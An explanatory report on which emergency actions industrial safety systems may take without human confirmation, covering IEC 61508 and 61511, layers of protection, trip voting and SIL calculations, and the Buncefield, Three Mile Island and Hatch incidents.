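# Which emergency actions industrial control systems can take without human confirmation

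## How plants separate normal control from emergency protection

Industrial control systems are the sensors, computers and powered valves that run refineries, chemical plants, power stations and similar sites. Most of what they do is routine, such as holding a temperature steady or keeping a tank from overflowing. Some also take emergency actions, such as sounding alarms, cutting off fuel, or stopping machinery and keeping it stopped, often without needing a person's approval. In the process industries (such as chemicals, oil and gas, paper and non-nuclear power), engineers normally use separate equipment for these actions from the equipment that runs the plant day to day. Two International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standards, IEC 61508 and IEC 61511, set the rules for this emergency equipment.

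Suppose a pressure vessel runs at 10 bar and its walls can withstand 20. Liquid enters through a feed valve. A sensor measures the pressure, and a controller opens the valve slightly when the pressure drops and closes it slightly when the pressure rises. The sensor, controller and valve make up the control system, which the standards call the "basic process control system". It adjusts the valve all day without human confirmation, but these adjustments are not considered emergency actions.

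Now suppose the controller fails and leaves the feed valve wide open, so the pressure climbs. A different sensor is wired to a different controller, which has a limit of 15 bar. When the pressure reaches that limit, this second controller cuts the power to a second valve on the same pipe, and a spring drives that valve shut. The second sensor, controller and valve form the safety system (in the standards, "safety instrumented system"). The controller is its logic solver, which takes in readings, applies a rule to them and switches the outputs. The valve is its final element, the device that does the physical work, which elsewhere might be a circuit breaker or a motor. With the feed cut off, the pump can no longer push the pressure past the vessel's limit. This condition is the safe state, and the automatic move into it is a trip. Closing the feed at 15 bar is one safety function, and a single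 safety system can perform many.

Cutting off a feed is one of the simpler emergency actions. According to *Functional Safety* (2009), the Bureau of Indian Standards' unaltered reissue of the 2003 edition of IEC 61511, a process may have to pass through several intermediate states before it reaches the final safe one, and some processes are safe only under continuous control. For example, switching everything off is the wrong response for a vessel that needs constant cooling.

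Plants use separate sensors, controllers and valves for control and protection because the control system can itself cause the emergency. In the example, the failed controller created the danger, so a protective rule inside that controller, acting on the same valve, would have failed too. Engineers call this a common cause failure. The cause can be as ordinary as a deposit that plugs both a relief valve and the safety system's sensors. Under the Bureau of Indian Standards text, designers who do not build the control system to the safety standard must keep it "separate and independent" enough that it cannot compromise the safety system.

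The two systems may still exchange operating information, and they may even share a sensor or a valve if an analysis shows that the resulting risk is acceptable. If a safety system also does non-safety work, adequate independence covers programming as well as breakdowns. Nobody with access to the non-safety software may be able to use it to cause a dangerous failure of a safety function.

### The layers of protection

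The safety system is one of several defences around the vessel. The IEC calls each one a protection layer, meaning any independent mechanism that reduces risk by control, prevention or mitigation. Prevention makes the hazardous event less likely, and mitigation reduces the harm if it happens. The table applies the layers in the Bureau of Indian Standards text to the vessel, using invented pressures.

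| Layer | Example at the vessel | Who or what acts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal control | The controller adjusts the feed valve to hold 10 bar | Automatic, under an operator's supervision |
| Alarm with operator action | A horn sounds at 13 bar and the operator cuts the feed | Automatic alarm, human response |
| Automatic prevention | The safety system shuts the second valve at 15 bar; a relief valve opens at 18 | Automatic; the relief valve needs no electronics |
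| Mitigation | Detectors confirm a gas leak and the safety system vents the vessel to a safe place | Often automatic, sometimes an operator |
| Plant emergency response | Staff evacuate the site | People following procedures |
| Community emergency response | An emergency broadcast warns the neighbours | Mostly people |

The diagram behind this table puts alarms with operator action and automatic trips in the same ring, under prevention, without ranking the methods. An alarm therefore need not come before a trip, though it is often useful if it does. The control system is also a layer, but a weak one. Unless it is built to the safety standard, designers must assume that it reduces risk by less than a factor of ten, and must consider that it may have caused the problem.

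Whether an action needs a human depends on the specific function, not on whether it belongs to the safety system. The relief valve is fully automatic but sits outside the safety system. A safety system can also include a person. If a protective action depends on an operator who hears an alarm and closes a valve, designers must state how available and reliable that operator is and include the figure in their calculations for the system.

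### From relays to IEC 61508 and IEC 61511

Before the 1980s, safety systems used electromechanical relays, which are switches that an electric current opens and closes, according to *Functional Safety*, a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (Lundteigen, 2026). When the pressure switch on the vessel opened, the relay circuit would switch off and cut power to the valve. The protective logic was in the wiring, so changing a rule meant rewiring the cabinet.

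Programmable logic controllers came next. These are industrial computers that read inputs and switch outputs according to a stored program. Many automation and safety engineers doubted that they belonged in safety systems. Engineers could follow and check a relay circuit, but a software fault might stay hidden for years until an unusual operating condition triggered it. There was no widely accepted practice for writing safety-critical software. Software was also easier to modify, so a well-meant update could introduce a new fault. But programmable controllers could diagnose and report their own faults, and they could handle protective logic for plants so large that hard-wiring it would have been nearly impossible. They also made remote operation practical.

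Programmable controllers won acceptance for emergency protection under conditions that companies wrote down through the IEC and other bodies, including in IEC 61508, first published in 1998. Of the earlier objections to these controllers, the one about modification bears most directly on who holds authority. Changing a protective rule in a relay system took a person with tools at the cabinet, whereas any person or system that can load a program can change one in a programmable controller.

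IEC 61508 is the general standard for any industry that uses electrical, electronic or programmable equipment to keep people safe. According to Lundteigen, four of its seven parts are mandatory for anyone who wants to comply, and three are guidance. It is mainly for manufacturers, who have the logic solvers and safety sensors they sell certified against it. IEC 61511 is the process industry's own version, for companies that design, assemble and use whole safety systems. So the maker of the vessel's logic solver follows IEC 61508, and the refinery that buys it and writes the 15-bar rule follows IEC 61511. One exception is a refinery that programs its logic solver in a general-purpose language such as C, instead of the restricted languages that process engineers normally use. It would have to follow IEC 61508 for that software.

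Neither standard assigns authority by job title. The scope clause in the Bureau of Indian Standards text leaves open who is responsible for meeting the requirements, since that depends on the company's safety planning and on national regulations. It places no direct requirement on the individual operator or maintenance worker. The company must identify the people and departments responsible for each stage of the work, tell them so, and make sure they are competent. Where national or local law sets its own process safety rules, the law takes precedence.

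As of December 2026, the second edition of IEC 61511's main part, IEC's *Functional safety* (2016), is in force with a 2017 amendment. IEC (2026) still included it in the February 2026 pack of the complete series. IEC (2016) gave the text a stability date of 2026, when the responsible committee confirms, amends, replaces or withdraws it, so a revision may be near. The full text that is free to read is the 2003 edition. The second edition has nearly the same clause structure, apart from a rewritten clause on programming, but individual requirements may differ. The main changes in 2016 included new requirements on security risk assessment and management of change, and expanded requirements on using the control system as a protection layer.

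The current edition of IEC 61508 is the second, published in 2010. A third is likely in early 2027, according to *Standards Development*, a page from the 61508 Association, an industry group whose members work on the revisions. In June 2026, IEC registered the final text of the standard's new software part for formal approval.

### Four powers over an emergency action

Authority over the vessel's emergency shutdown includes four separate powers: to start the action, to block it, to end it, and to change the rules that govern it. A plant can give each power to a different person or machine. IEC does not list these powers, but the requirements in the Bureau of Indian Standards text divide naturally into these four groups.

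Starting a shutdown is the most widely shared power, because both the logic solver and people can do it. The logic solver can trip the vessel when the pressure passes 15 bar. It may also have to do so when it detects a dangerous fault in its own equipment, if the plant's policy is to shut down rather than keep running during repairs. Unless the safety system's specification provides otherwise, designers must also include a manual control, such as an emergency stop button, that operates the valves or other final elements without going through the logic solver. The button therefore still works if the logic solver has crashed.

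Blocking an emergency action, usually called bypassing it, means preventing it from happening when its trigger conditions are met. The IEC definition of a bypass includes ignoring a sensor's signal, holding an output in its normal position and running a pipe around a valve. Technicians need bypasses to test and repair equipment while the plant runs. The 2003 edition of the IEC standard calls for key locks or passwords on bypass switches.

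Ending an emergency action is a separate power because the danger can pass before the plant is ready to restart. The valve does not reopen just because the vessel's pressure has fallen back to 10 bar. Under the Bureau of Indian Standards text, the safety system must hold the process in the safe state until a reset, unless the specification provides otherwise. The requirement does not name who or what initiates the reset, which is left to the specification.

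The power to change the rules includes moving the trip point from 15 bar to 17, or removing the function altogether. Operators do not have this power on their normal screens, which designers must build to prevent changes to the safety program. Changes go through a separate, secured engineering interface, typically a computer called an engineering workstation. Before anyone changes the program, the company must have a change-control procedure, analyse how the proposed change would affect safety, and authorise it.

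Almost anything may start a shutdown, but locks, specifications and procedures restrict the other three powers. This makes sense for a vessel like this one, since a needless trip mostly interrupts production, while a bad bypass or a premature restart can leave people unprotected. The balance is harder to strike where a sudden stop is itself dangerous. The power to change the rules can also have the same effect as each of the other powers. Raising the trip point beyond anything the sensor can read in effect blocks the function, lowering it to 9 bar starts a shutdown, and removing the reset requirement lets the shutdown end by itself.

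### What "without human confirmation" means

The system trips at 15 bar without human confirmation, but people chose that limit and the valve. The Bureau of Indian Standards text sets out how they must make these choices. They first carry out a hazard and risk assessment, which describes each hazardous event, its possible causes (including human error), its likelihood and its severity. They then use the assessment to determine how much extra protection the vessel needs and which layer should provide it.

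They then write a safety requirements specification. It defines the safe state for each safety function, the measurements and their trip points, the outputs, and the logic that connects the measurements to the outputs. It also covers how fast the system must respond, how manual shutdown works, how the system resets, and which bypasses exist and how people clear them. This sets the rules for starting, blocking and ending the action before the equipment exists. Under a separate requirement, the company must have a procedure for changing those rules in place before anyone modifies the system.

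After installation, engineers test the system against its specification, including the shutdown sequence, the reset and the bypasses. Before the hazard is present (for the vessel, before the first feed goes in), an assessment team must confirm that the system matches its specification and that the operating and emergency procedures are in place. The team must include at least one senior person from outside the design project.

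People therefore decide on the trip in advance, perhaps years earlier, by setting a general rule, such as closing a particular valve whenever a pressure reading passes 15 bar. No one checks the particular case before the trip, so a faulty sensor can trigger one when the vessel is healthy, which is called a spurious trip. The specification has to include a maximum allowable rate of spurious trips, so the people who approve it accept that some shutdowns will be unnecessary.

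A failure to trip is harder to plan for than a false trip, because automatic trip rules cover only the hazards that someone thought of. A hazard that the assessment missed may have no sensor or trip point. Unless another layer of protection catches it, the plant depends on an operator noticing that something is wrong and pressing the emergency shutdown button.

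## Automatic shutdown in process plants

In an automatic shutdown, the safety system reads the sensors and closes the valve without human approval. For example, the pressure vessel from the previous section normally runs at 10 bar, and its safety system closes the feed at 15 bar. The only difference here is that the vessel has three pressure sensors instead of one.

### From the pressure reading to the closed valve

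Suppose the control system fails and leaves the feed wide open. The trip then goes as follows:

1. Three pressure transmitters, which are sensors that report a measurement as an electric current, each send a reading to the logic solver.
2. The logic solver compares each reading with the trip point of 15 bar.
3. When at least two of the three readings are above 15 bar, the logic solver switches off one of its outputs.
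4. That output was powering a solenoid valve, a small electrically operated valve that supplies compressed air to the large shutdown valve on the feed pipe. Without power, the solenoid valve shifts and lets the air escape.
5. The air had been holding a spring compressed. The spring now expands and pushes the shutdown valve closed.

Lundteigen's *Safety-instrumented systems*, another Norwegian course text, describes a similar chain for a tank with a single transmitter. Engineers call the trip point the "high high" setpoint to distinguish it from a lower "high" setpoint that only triggers an alarm.

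The logic solver's program does not require operators to confirm any step of the shutdown, though screens in the control room show them what has happened. The safety system usually also sends a command to the control system, but engineers don't count that command when they calculate how reliable the shutdown is.

Speed is one reason to shut down a process without human confirmation. The whole shutdown sequence has to finish within the process safety time, the time between a dangerous deviation and the harm it would cause if nothing intervened. If pressure in the vessel would rise from 15 bar to the 20-bar limit in one minute, and the valve needs 20 seconds to close, an operator would have at most 40 seconds to notice, understand and respond. The *Safety Instrumented Systems Engineering Handbook* (2017), from the US engineering consultancy Kenexis, recommends automatic shutdown where a process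 has left its safe limits and the risk is too great to manage manually.

### Why losing power causes a trip

The shutdown valve closes when it loses power, a design that engineers call de-energize-to-trip. Instrumentation Tools' *1oo1 Voting Architecture*, a page on a forum for instrument engineers, describes this as the typical arrangement in safety systems. With this design, many breakdowns, such as a cut cable, a blown fuse or a loss of compressed air, produce the safe result by closing the valve, just as a real trip would. Some transmitters also send zero or an out-of-range value when they detect an internal fault, so that the logic solver does not treat a bad reading as valid.

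This also means that starting a shutdown requires no authority. An electrician who pulls the wrong fuse will shut off the feed, just as the logic solver would.

Engineers call equipment like this fail-safe, but it fails safely only under certain faults. A seized shutdown valve will stay open even with the power off. A miscalibrated transmitter may read 12 bar when the true pressure is 16, and its signal will look normal.

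Some protective equipment, such as a motor-driven cooling pump that must start in an emergency, needs power to reach its safe state. For this equipment, the Bureau of Indian Standards text requires designers to add a backup supply, such as batteries, and to make sure that the system detects both a broken circuit and a loss of power.

### Two-out-of-three voting

A single pressure transmitter can fail in two opposite ways. Its reading can stick at 10 bar, so that the safety system misses a real emergency, or jump to 16 bar for no reason, so that the system shuts down a plant that is running normally.

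Adding a second transmitter reduces either missed trips or false trips, but not both. If either transmitter can cause a trip (one-out-of-two voting), a single stuck transmitter can't prevent one, but there are now two devices that can cause a false trip. If both must agree (two-out-of-two), a single false reading can't cause a trip, but either transmitter can prevent a necessary one by sticking.

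The vessel has a third transmitter to allow two-out-of-three voting. If one transmitter sticks low, the other two can still trip the vessel, and if one jumps high, it cannot cause a trip by itself. Instrumentation Tools' *2oo3 Voting Architecture* describes this as tolerance of one failure in each direction. The logic solver counts the votes, and no operator decides between the transmitters when they disagree.

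The three-transmitter scheme depends on the transmitters failing independently. If a technician miscalibrates all three in the same way, their readings will match but be wrong.

### How a plant grants the authority to trip

People approve the trip in advance, starting with the hazard analysis. A widely used method is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a workshop for people who know the plant's design, operation and maintenance. They divide the plant's drawings into sections and combine a process measurement, such as pressure or flow, with a guideword, such as "more", "less" or "reverse". For "more pressure" in the vessel, they ask what could raise the pressure, what would happen then, and which safeguards already exist. Lundteigen's *Functional Safety* gives the example of a vessel that could explode if its outlet valve closes by mistake.

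The next step is to decide how reliable the protection must be. Many companies use layer of protection analysis, in which a team estimates how often each cause occurs and multiplies that by the chance that each existing safeguard fails. The result is the frequency of the accident without the new safety function. If it exceeds the tolerable frequency, the new function must be reliable enough to reduce it to that level.

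Depending on the industry, authorities, companies or society decide what frequency is tolerable. Lundteigen points out that any such threshold implies that some deaths or injuries are acceptable if they are rare enough. The offshore oil and gas industry, for example, often tolerates the loss of a main safety function, such as the control room or the escape routes, no more than once in 10,000 years.

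The team then expresses the required reliability as a safety integrity level (SIL), which belongs to one safety function and not to the safety system as a whole. For functions that face no more than about one demand a year, the levels correspond to these ranges of the probability of failure on demand (PFD):

| Level | PFD | Chance of failing when needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | Between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 |
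| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | Between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 |

Functions that act more often, or all the time, have a separate scale based on dangerous failures per hour. Higher levels also bring stricter rules for the hardware, the software and the way people work on them. Under the Bureau of Indian Standards text, designers should avoid SIL 4, the highest level, where reasonably practicable, because its performance is hard to achieve and maintain. They should consider changing the process or adding other layers of protection instead.

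All of this goes into the safety requirements specification. The table below lists some of the items that clause 10.3 of the Bureau of Indian Standards text requires, with invented entries for the vessel.

| Item in the specification | Entry for the vessel |
| --- | --- |
| Safe state | Feed shut off |
| Source and rate of demands | Control system fault leaves the feed open, once in ten years |
| Measurement and trip point | Vessel pressure, 15 bar |
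| Logic | Trip when any two of three transmitters read above 15 bar |
| Output action | Shutdown valve closes tightly |
| Response time | Valve fully closed within 20 seconds |
| Effect of power loss | Trip (de-energize-to-trip) |
| Reliability | SIL 2 |
| Testing | Once a year |
| Manual shutdown | Button in the control room, independent of the logic solver |
| Maximum spurious trip rate | Once in 20 years |
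| Response to a detected fault | Repair within three days or shut down |

Once the responsible people have approved these entries and the system has passed its checks, the trip needs no further permission. The list in the 2016 edition, which Lundteigen reproduces, is similar but more explicit in places. For example, it requires a maximum spurious trip rate for each safety function, while the 2003 text requires only a rate.

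### A worked example

The "SIL 2" in that table comes from a short calculation. Suppose the feed control fails dangerously 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years. The relief valve on the vessel has a PFD of 0.01, so it fails to open once in every hundred times it should. The company will tolerate a burst vessel at most 2 times in a million years. The safety function therefore needs:

required PFD = tolerable frequency ÷ (demand rate × PFD of the relief valve)

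= 0.000002 ÷ (0.1 × 0.01) = 0.002

A PFD of 0.002 falls in the SIL 2 range. The function still has to achieve 0.002, because a PFD of 0.009 is also in that range but would let the vessel burst more than four times as often as the company allows.

For simplicity, this calculation assumes that only the sensors can fail, not the logic solver or the shutdown valve. The formulas, from Lundteigen's *Reliability Analysis*, are for dangerous undetected failures, which stop the function from working without giving any sign. Each sensor has such a failure once in a million hours on average (λ = 0.000001 per hour), and technicians test it once a year (τ = 8,760 hours).

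**One sensor.** The chance that the sensor has failed by time t after a test is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very close to λt when the number is small. It starts at zero after each test, because the technicians repair whatever they find, and climbs to λτ, or 0.00876, just before the next one. The PFD is the average over the year, which is half the final value:

PFD = λτ ÷ 2 = 0.00876 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.0044

This is more than twice the permitted 0.002, so one sensor is not enough, although it would pass a check against the SIL 2 range alone.

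With a two-out-of-three arrangement, the function fails only if at least two sensors have failed. There are three possible pairs, and the chance that both sensors in a given pair have failed by time t is about (λt)². Averaged over the year, this is (λτ)² ÷ 3 for each pair, or (λτ)² for all three. The result is about 0.00008, less than a fiftieth of the figure for one sensor.

That figure is too good to be true, because it assumes that the sensors always fail independently. Engineers usually correct it with a beta factor (β), the share of failures that come from a common cause and take out all the sensors together. With a β of 10%:

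PFD = ((1 − β)λτ)² + βλτ ÷ 2

= 0.00006 + 0.00044 ≈ 0.0005

The function passes, with a PFD a quarter of what the company permits. Nearly nine-tenths of what remains comes from the common-cause term, so buying a fourth identical sensor would achieve very little. The same method gives these results for the other ways of voting:

| Arrangement | PFD if failures are independent | PFD with 10% common cause | Can one false high reading cause a trip? |
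| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One sensor | λτ ÷ 2 = 0.0044 | 0.0044 | Yes |
| One out of two | (λτ)² ÷ 3 = 0.00003 | 0.0005 | Yes |
| Two out of two | λτ = 0.0088 | 0.0083 | No |
| Two out of three | (λτ)² = 0.00008 | 0.0005 | No |

When failures that affect several sensors at once are included, two-out-of-three voting protects the vessel about as well as one-out-of-two. The main benefit of the third sensor is that a single false reading cannot trigger a shutdown.

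These results depend on the failure rates used. Lundteigen compares two figures for pressure transmitters. One manufacturer gives roughly 0.04 dangerous undetected failures per million hours for its product, while an industry handbook based on field experience gives 2 for transmitters in general, about 50 times as many. Manufacturers often leave out failures that come from installation and use, and they hear little from customers after the guarantee ends. A single sensor on the vessel would pass easily at the manufacturer's rate, with a PFD of about 0.0002, but fail badly at the handbook's rate, with a PFD of 0.009. Even the two-out-of-three arrangement would rise to 0.0011 at the handbook's rate.

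The result also depends on how common-cause failures are modelled. The PDS method, a Norwegian alternative, doubles the common-cause term for two-out-of-three voting. With the handbook's failure rate, this gives a PFD of 0.0021, slightly too high to meet the target. Testing every six months instead of every year would lower the PFD to about 0.001. Because a favourable choice of data can make a weak design look adequate, the IEC standards also set a minimum number of spare devices for each part of a function, regardless of the calculated PFD.

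The most optimistic assumption is that the logic solver and valve never fail. In one of Lundteigen's examples, a complete function has three of these sensors, one logic solver and two shutdown valves, either of which can stop the flow. Its PFD is 0.0022, about two-thirds of which comes from the valves. That function would meet SIL 2 but would be slightly too unreliable for the vessel.

### Manual shutdown

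People can also start a shutdown with a manual control, which clause 11.2.8 of the Bureau of Indian Standards text normally requires to be independent of the logic solver. A de-energize-to-trip design makes this simple, because pressing an emergency stop button in the solenoid valve's power circuit cuts the power and the spring closes the shutdown valve.

Many emergency buttons rely on a logic solver to carry out the shutdown. In a design from the Norwegian offshore industry that Lundteigen reproduces, the button sends a signal to the logic solver of the emergency shutdown system, which then opens the circuit breakers. Because that logic solver is separate from the one that handles ordinary process trips, the button still works if the process shutdown system fails, but not if the emergency shutdown system fails. An emergency stop on a computer screen depends on still more equipment.

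Offshore, the process shutdown system acts automatically on high pressure and similar deviations, but it closes valves and stops machines only around the affected equipment. The emergency shutdown system acts on the whole facility and can cut its main power. It starts when a person presses a button or when detectors confirm gas or fire. Each of its levels triggers the ones below it, so an order to prepare to abandon the platform triggers every lower level, down to the process shutdown.

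### Faults inside the safety system

The safety system may also have to shut the plant down because of a fault in the system itself. Modern logic solvers and transmitters test themselves continuously. When such a test, or anything else, reveals a dangerous fault, the response required by clause 11.3 of the Bureau of Indian Standards text depends on whether the safety function can still work.

If one of the vessel's three transmitters fails, the other two can still trip the vessel. The company may either take a specified action to reach the safe state or keep running while technicians repair the transmitter. The repair has a time limit because the calculation of the probability of failure on demand (PFD) assumed a certain repair time. If the technicians exceed the limit, the company must take the specified action, which may shut down the whole process or only the part that relies on the faulty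 equipment.

The rule is stricter for a part that has no spare, such as a single shutdown valve. The company may keep the plant running during the repair only if additional measures reduce the risk at least as much as the fault-free safety system would. If a function with no spare acts continuously to keep the process safe, the plant may not keep running during the repair. The system must detect the fault and finish the specified action before the hazardous event could occur.

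The designers must also decide how the vessel's logic solver votes while one transmitter is out. If it counts the faulty transmitter as a vote to trip, either of the other two can shut the vessel down alone, so a single false reading will cause a shutdown. If it ignores the faulty transmitter and still requires two votes, both of the others must work for the vessel to shut down, which is the weakest arrangement in the table above.

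In these cases the plant can stop while the pressure is normal. Operators may mistake this for a spurious trip, but the people who approved the specification chose this behavior.

### Missed trips and spurious trips

Fail-safe design reduces missed trips but causes more spurious ones, because a loose connection that would otherwise disable the protection shuts down the plant instead. Lundteigen describes the extra stops as a consequence of putting safety ahead of production.

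If a transmitter gives a false high reading once in 50 years, a single-sensor trip system will stop its vessel needlessly once in 50 years. A site with 200 such systems would have about four needless shutdowns a year, or about eight if they all used one-out-of-two voting. Two-out-of-three voting makes needless shutdowns much rarer, because a second transmitter has to go wrong before technicians have repaired the first.

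A spurious trip loses production, and the sudden stop can also be dangerous. Some chemical processes are safer to continue until a particular reaction is complete, because stopping halfway could let the reaction run out of control. Lundteigen gives the example of a car airbag, which can make the driver lose control if it inflates during normal driving. Where no single state is safe in every situation, she advises choosing the one that suits the most critical mode of operation, which leaves some danger in the other modes.

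Several trips at once can create a hazard that none of them would create alone. If many vessels release gas at the same time to one flare, the chimney that burns off waste gas, they may overload it. The Bureau of Indian Standards text therefore requires the specification to identify individually safe states that create a hazard when they occur together, and combinations of outputs that the system must avoid.

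Every shutdown also leads to a restart, which takes the plant through pressures, temperatures and flows that do not occur in steady running. Limits that suit normal operation may not suit these conditions. The specification must cover any special requirements for restarting, and according to the text, start-up may need its own safety functions. A spurious trip exposes the plant to the risks of a restart without having prevented anything. A later section covers who may reset a trip.

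Repeated false trips also pose a less direct danger, because they give staff a motive to disable the function. In a review of past accidents in the process industries, Kenexis lists bypassed and defeated safety systems as a significant contributor.

A failure to trip and a spurious trip are still not equally serious. If the vessel's trip fails on demand, only the relief valve can prevent an explosion. The standards reflect this difference, since the safety integrity level (SIL) scale grades only the failure to act and lets each company set its tolerable rate of spurious trips. This priority is reasonable for a feed valve, but much less clearly so for a reaction that becomes dangerous when it stops halfway. For such a reaction, the maximum spurious trip rate deserves as much attention as the probability of failure on demand (PFD).

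### The cut-off that did not act at Buncefield

On 11 December 2005, an automatic shutdown failed at the Buncefield oil depot in Hemel Hempstead, near London, causing the largest fire in peacetime Britain. The two British regulators that jointly investigated the explosion, known together as the Competent Authority, published the official account, *Buncefield* (2011).

Petrol had been flowing by pipeline into Tank 912 since the previous evening. The tank's level gauge supplied the control room display and its three high-level alarms. An independent high-level switch, set above those alarms, was supposed to close the valves on the incoming pipelines and sound a further alarm without human action.

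At 3:05 a.m. the gauge stuck and showed a steady level while the tank kept filling, so none of the three alarms sounded. The supervisors usually relied on alarms, and they did not know that the flow in the pipeline rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour shortly before the explosion. When the petrol reached the high-level switch, the switch did not operate. By 5:37 a.m. petrol was spilling from vents in the roof. A cloud of vapour formed and grew to about 360 metres across.

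Tanker drivers and passers-by saw the cloud and alerted staff. At 6:01 a.m. somebody pressed the fire alarm button, which also started the firewater pump. The cloud exploded almost at once, and the investigators thought a spark from the pump starting had probably ignited it. More than 250,000 litres of petrol had escaped by then. The explosion injured over 40 people but killed nobody, partly because the neighbouring industrial estate was quiet early on a Sunday. The fire engulfed more than 20 tanks and burned for five days.

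The high-level switch on Tank 912 failed because its test lever had no padlock. The switch was designed to trigger when the tank's floating lid rose and lifted a weight. Technicians could test it by raising a lever on the outside, which imitated this movement. The lever was meant to be horizontal in normal operation. It could also be lowered to test the same type of switch on tanks where it detected a low level, but lowering it on a high-level switch disabled the switch. A padlock was meant to hold the lever horizontal.

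The manufacturer, TAV Engineering, had not made the padlock's purpose clear. The contractor that installed the switch, Motherwell Control Systems, apparently thought the padlock was meant to prevent tampering and did not fit it. After the periodic tests, technicians left the lever either in the disabled position or free to fall into it.

The PFD formulas would not have revealed this problem, because they assume that each test returns a device to as-good-as-new condition and so that more testing always improves protection. At Buncefield, testing the switch could leave it disabled, and the alarm that sounded during the test gave false reassurance. Engineers call such errors of design, installation or use systematic failures. The calculation largely leaves them out, so the standards address them through reviews, training and careful procedures. The Competent Authority found that the site had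 replaced the switch in 2004 without one of these safeguards, a formal review of the change.

The manual fallback was missing too, because nobody had ever connected the red emergency stop button on the tank display, which was supposed to close all the valves beside the tanks. Several supervisors did not know this, and Motherwell had never tested the button. A working button might have helped, although the valves could have taken several minutes to close. To stop the pipeline that was filling Tank 912, the control room could otherwise only telephone another terminal or have someone use an emergency call point on the neighbouring site. Even so, someone would first have had to realise that the tank was overflowing, and the frozen gauge hid that.

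The gauge had already stuck 14 times since the end of August. Supervisors sometimes freed it and did not always record the fault. In 2004, managers also kept Tank 912 in use for about three months when they knew its earlier high-level switch was not working, and they ran another busy petrol tank without one for at least nine months. In the terms of clause 11.3, they ran both tanks without a working safety function and without the extra measures that should have replaced it. Everyone in the control room could also change the gauge system's alarm settings, though the investigators found no sign that this played a part.

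In 2010 a court fined five companies a total of about £4.35 million, including £1,000 each for TAV and Motherwell. The Competent Authority concluded that overfill protection should be independent of the equipment that monitors normal filling and should not depend on operators responding to alarms. Buncefield's switch already nominally met both conditions. After the explosion, TAV added a pin to the design to stop the lever dropping below horizontal.

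## Nuclear plants, pipelines and power grids

In a process plant, a logic solver can usually start a shutdown without human confirmation, but people hold most of the authority to block or end one. Other industries divide this authority differently. A nuclear reactor shuts down automatically, but its operators can switch off some of the emergency equipment that starts afterwards. On many gas pipelines, gas from a burst pipe keeps feeding a fire until a person decides to close a valve. On a power grid, relays cut power to whole neighbourhoods within a fraction of a second.

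### Reactor protection

A reactor trip drives control rods into the core, where they absorb neutrons and stop the chain reaction. The fuel still gives off heat from radioactive decay, so a tripped reactor isn't safe until something cools it. Reactors therefore have a second group of automatic functions, the engineered safety features, which include starting pumps and injecting water.

US rules for both groups rest on IEEE 603, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. *Appendix 7.1-C Guidance for Evaluation of Conformance to IEEE Std. 603* (2007) explains how staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, apply the 1991 edition. The system must start and carry out each protective action automatically. A designer who wants to leave one to the operators must justify that in the design basis, the document that sets out what the system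 must do.

Operators must also be able to start protective actions by hand. The manual controls must work during the accident they are meant for, and operators must be able to reach them in time. A computer failure must not prevent operators from starting these actions by hand.

Once a protective action starts, it must run to completion. NRC reviewers check the logic diagrams for "seal-in" features, which keep a command active after the signal that caused it has gone. If high pressure trips the reactor and the pressure returns to normal while the rods are still moving, the seal-in keeps them moving. IEEE 603 requires a deliberate operator action to return the system to normal, but allows designers to provide for deliberate intervention before the protective action is complete.

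On a loss of power, a reactor trip function should typically fail into the tripped state, like the feed valve in the previous section. For many engineered safety features, the preferred state is "as-is", meaning a running pump keeps running and an idle one stays idle. After power returns, the restart itself must not move equipment out of that state. Only a valid safety signal or an operator following plant procedures should do so.

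The guidance also sets rules on some points that the process standards leave to the company. When a computer-based system detects a failed sensor, it should put that sensor's channel into the tripped state, unless an operator has already bypassed the channel. Operators may block certain functions that would interfere with startup or shutdown, such as emergency injection on low pressure while the plant is deliberately depressurised. The system must restore a blocked function automatically when conditions change, which the NRC interprets to mean that the operator has no role in restoring it.

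The NRC also does not accept a numerical reliability target, such as a probability of failure on demand, as sufficient proof. It relies mainly on fixed design rules. The best known is the single-failure criterion, under which no single failure in the safety system may prevent a necessary protective action.

### Three Mile Island

The accident at Three Mile Island Unit 2, in Pennsylvania, began at about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, when the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), pressure in the reactor's cooling system then rose, a relief valve opened, and the reactor tripped automatically about eight seconds after the pumps stopped. The valve should have closed a few seconds later, but it stuck open. A light in the control room indicated only that the valve had received the command to close,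 so the valve appeared to be closed.

Cooling water escaped through the open valve. After about two minutes, the pressure had fallen far enough that the emergency injection pumps started, again automatically, and began to replace the lost water. Operators then shut down one pump and cut the flow from the other to a small fraction of its normal rate. They did this because the water level was rising in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the cooling system, and they had been trained not to let it fill completely, since they would then lose control of the pressure. But the level was rising because steam was forming elsewhere in the system, while the core was losing the water that covered it.

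More than two hours passed before anyone closed a backup valve and stopped the leak. About half the core melted. The Commission concluded that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on in its early stages.

The automatic equipment had acted correctly twice, but people reversed the second action, emergency injection. A rule that actions must go to completion would not necessarily have stopped them. IEEE 279, the forerunner of IEEE 603, already had such a rule in 1971. A reactor trip is complete once the rods are in, but emergency injection has no natural end point, so somebody eventually has to turn the pumps off.

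After the Three Mile Island accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) still let operators stop the automatic injection of cooling water, but no longer based on the pressurizer level alone. A bulletin issued a week after the accident told plants with the same make of reactor to keep the injection pumps running until specified conditions showed that the core had enough cooling. One option required at least 20 minutes of injection and water at least 50 degrees Fahrenheit (28 degrees Celsius) below its boiling point at the existing pressure.

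### An office computer that tripped a reactor

On 7 March 2008, safety systems at the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia automatically shut down Unit 2 for 48 hours when no shutdown was needed. Brian Krebs of the *Washington Post* reported that year that an engineer had installed a software update on a business-network computer that collected chemical and diagnostic data from a control system. The update synchronised data between the two, so when the computer restarted, it also reset the data on the control system. The safety systems treated the missing data as a drop in the water that cools the fuel.

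The engineer did not know that the update would synchronise the two machines. Southern Company, the plant's operator, told Krebs that the emergency systems had worked as designed and that the plant was never in danger. Its technicians already knew about the two-way connection, and the company later cut the network links between the affected servers.

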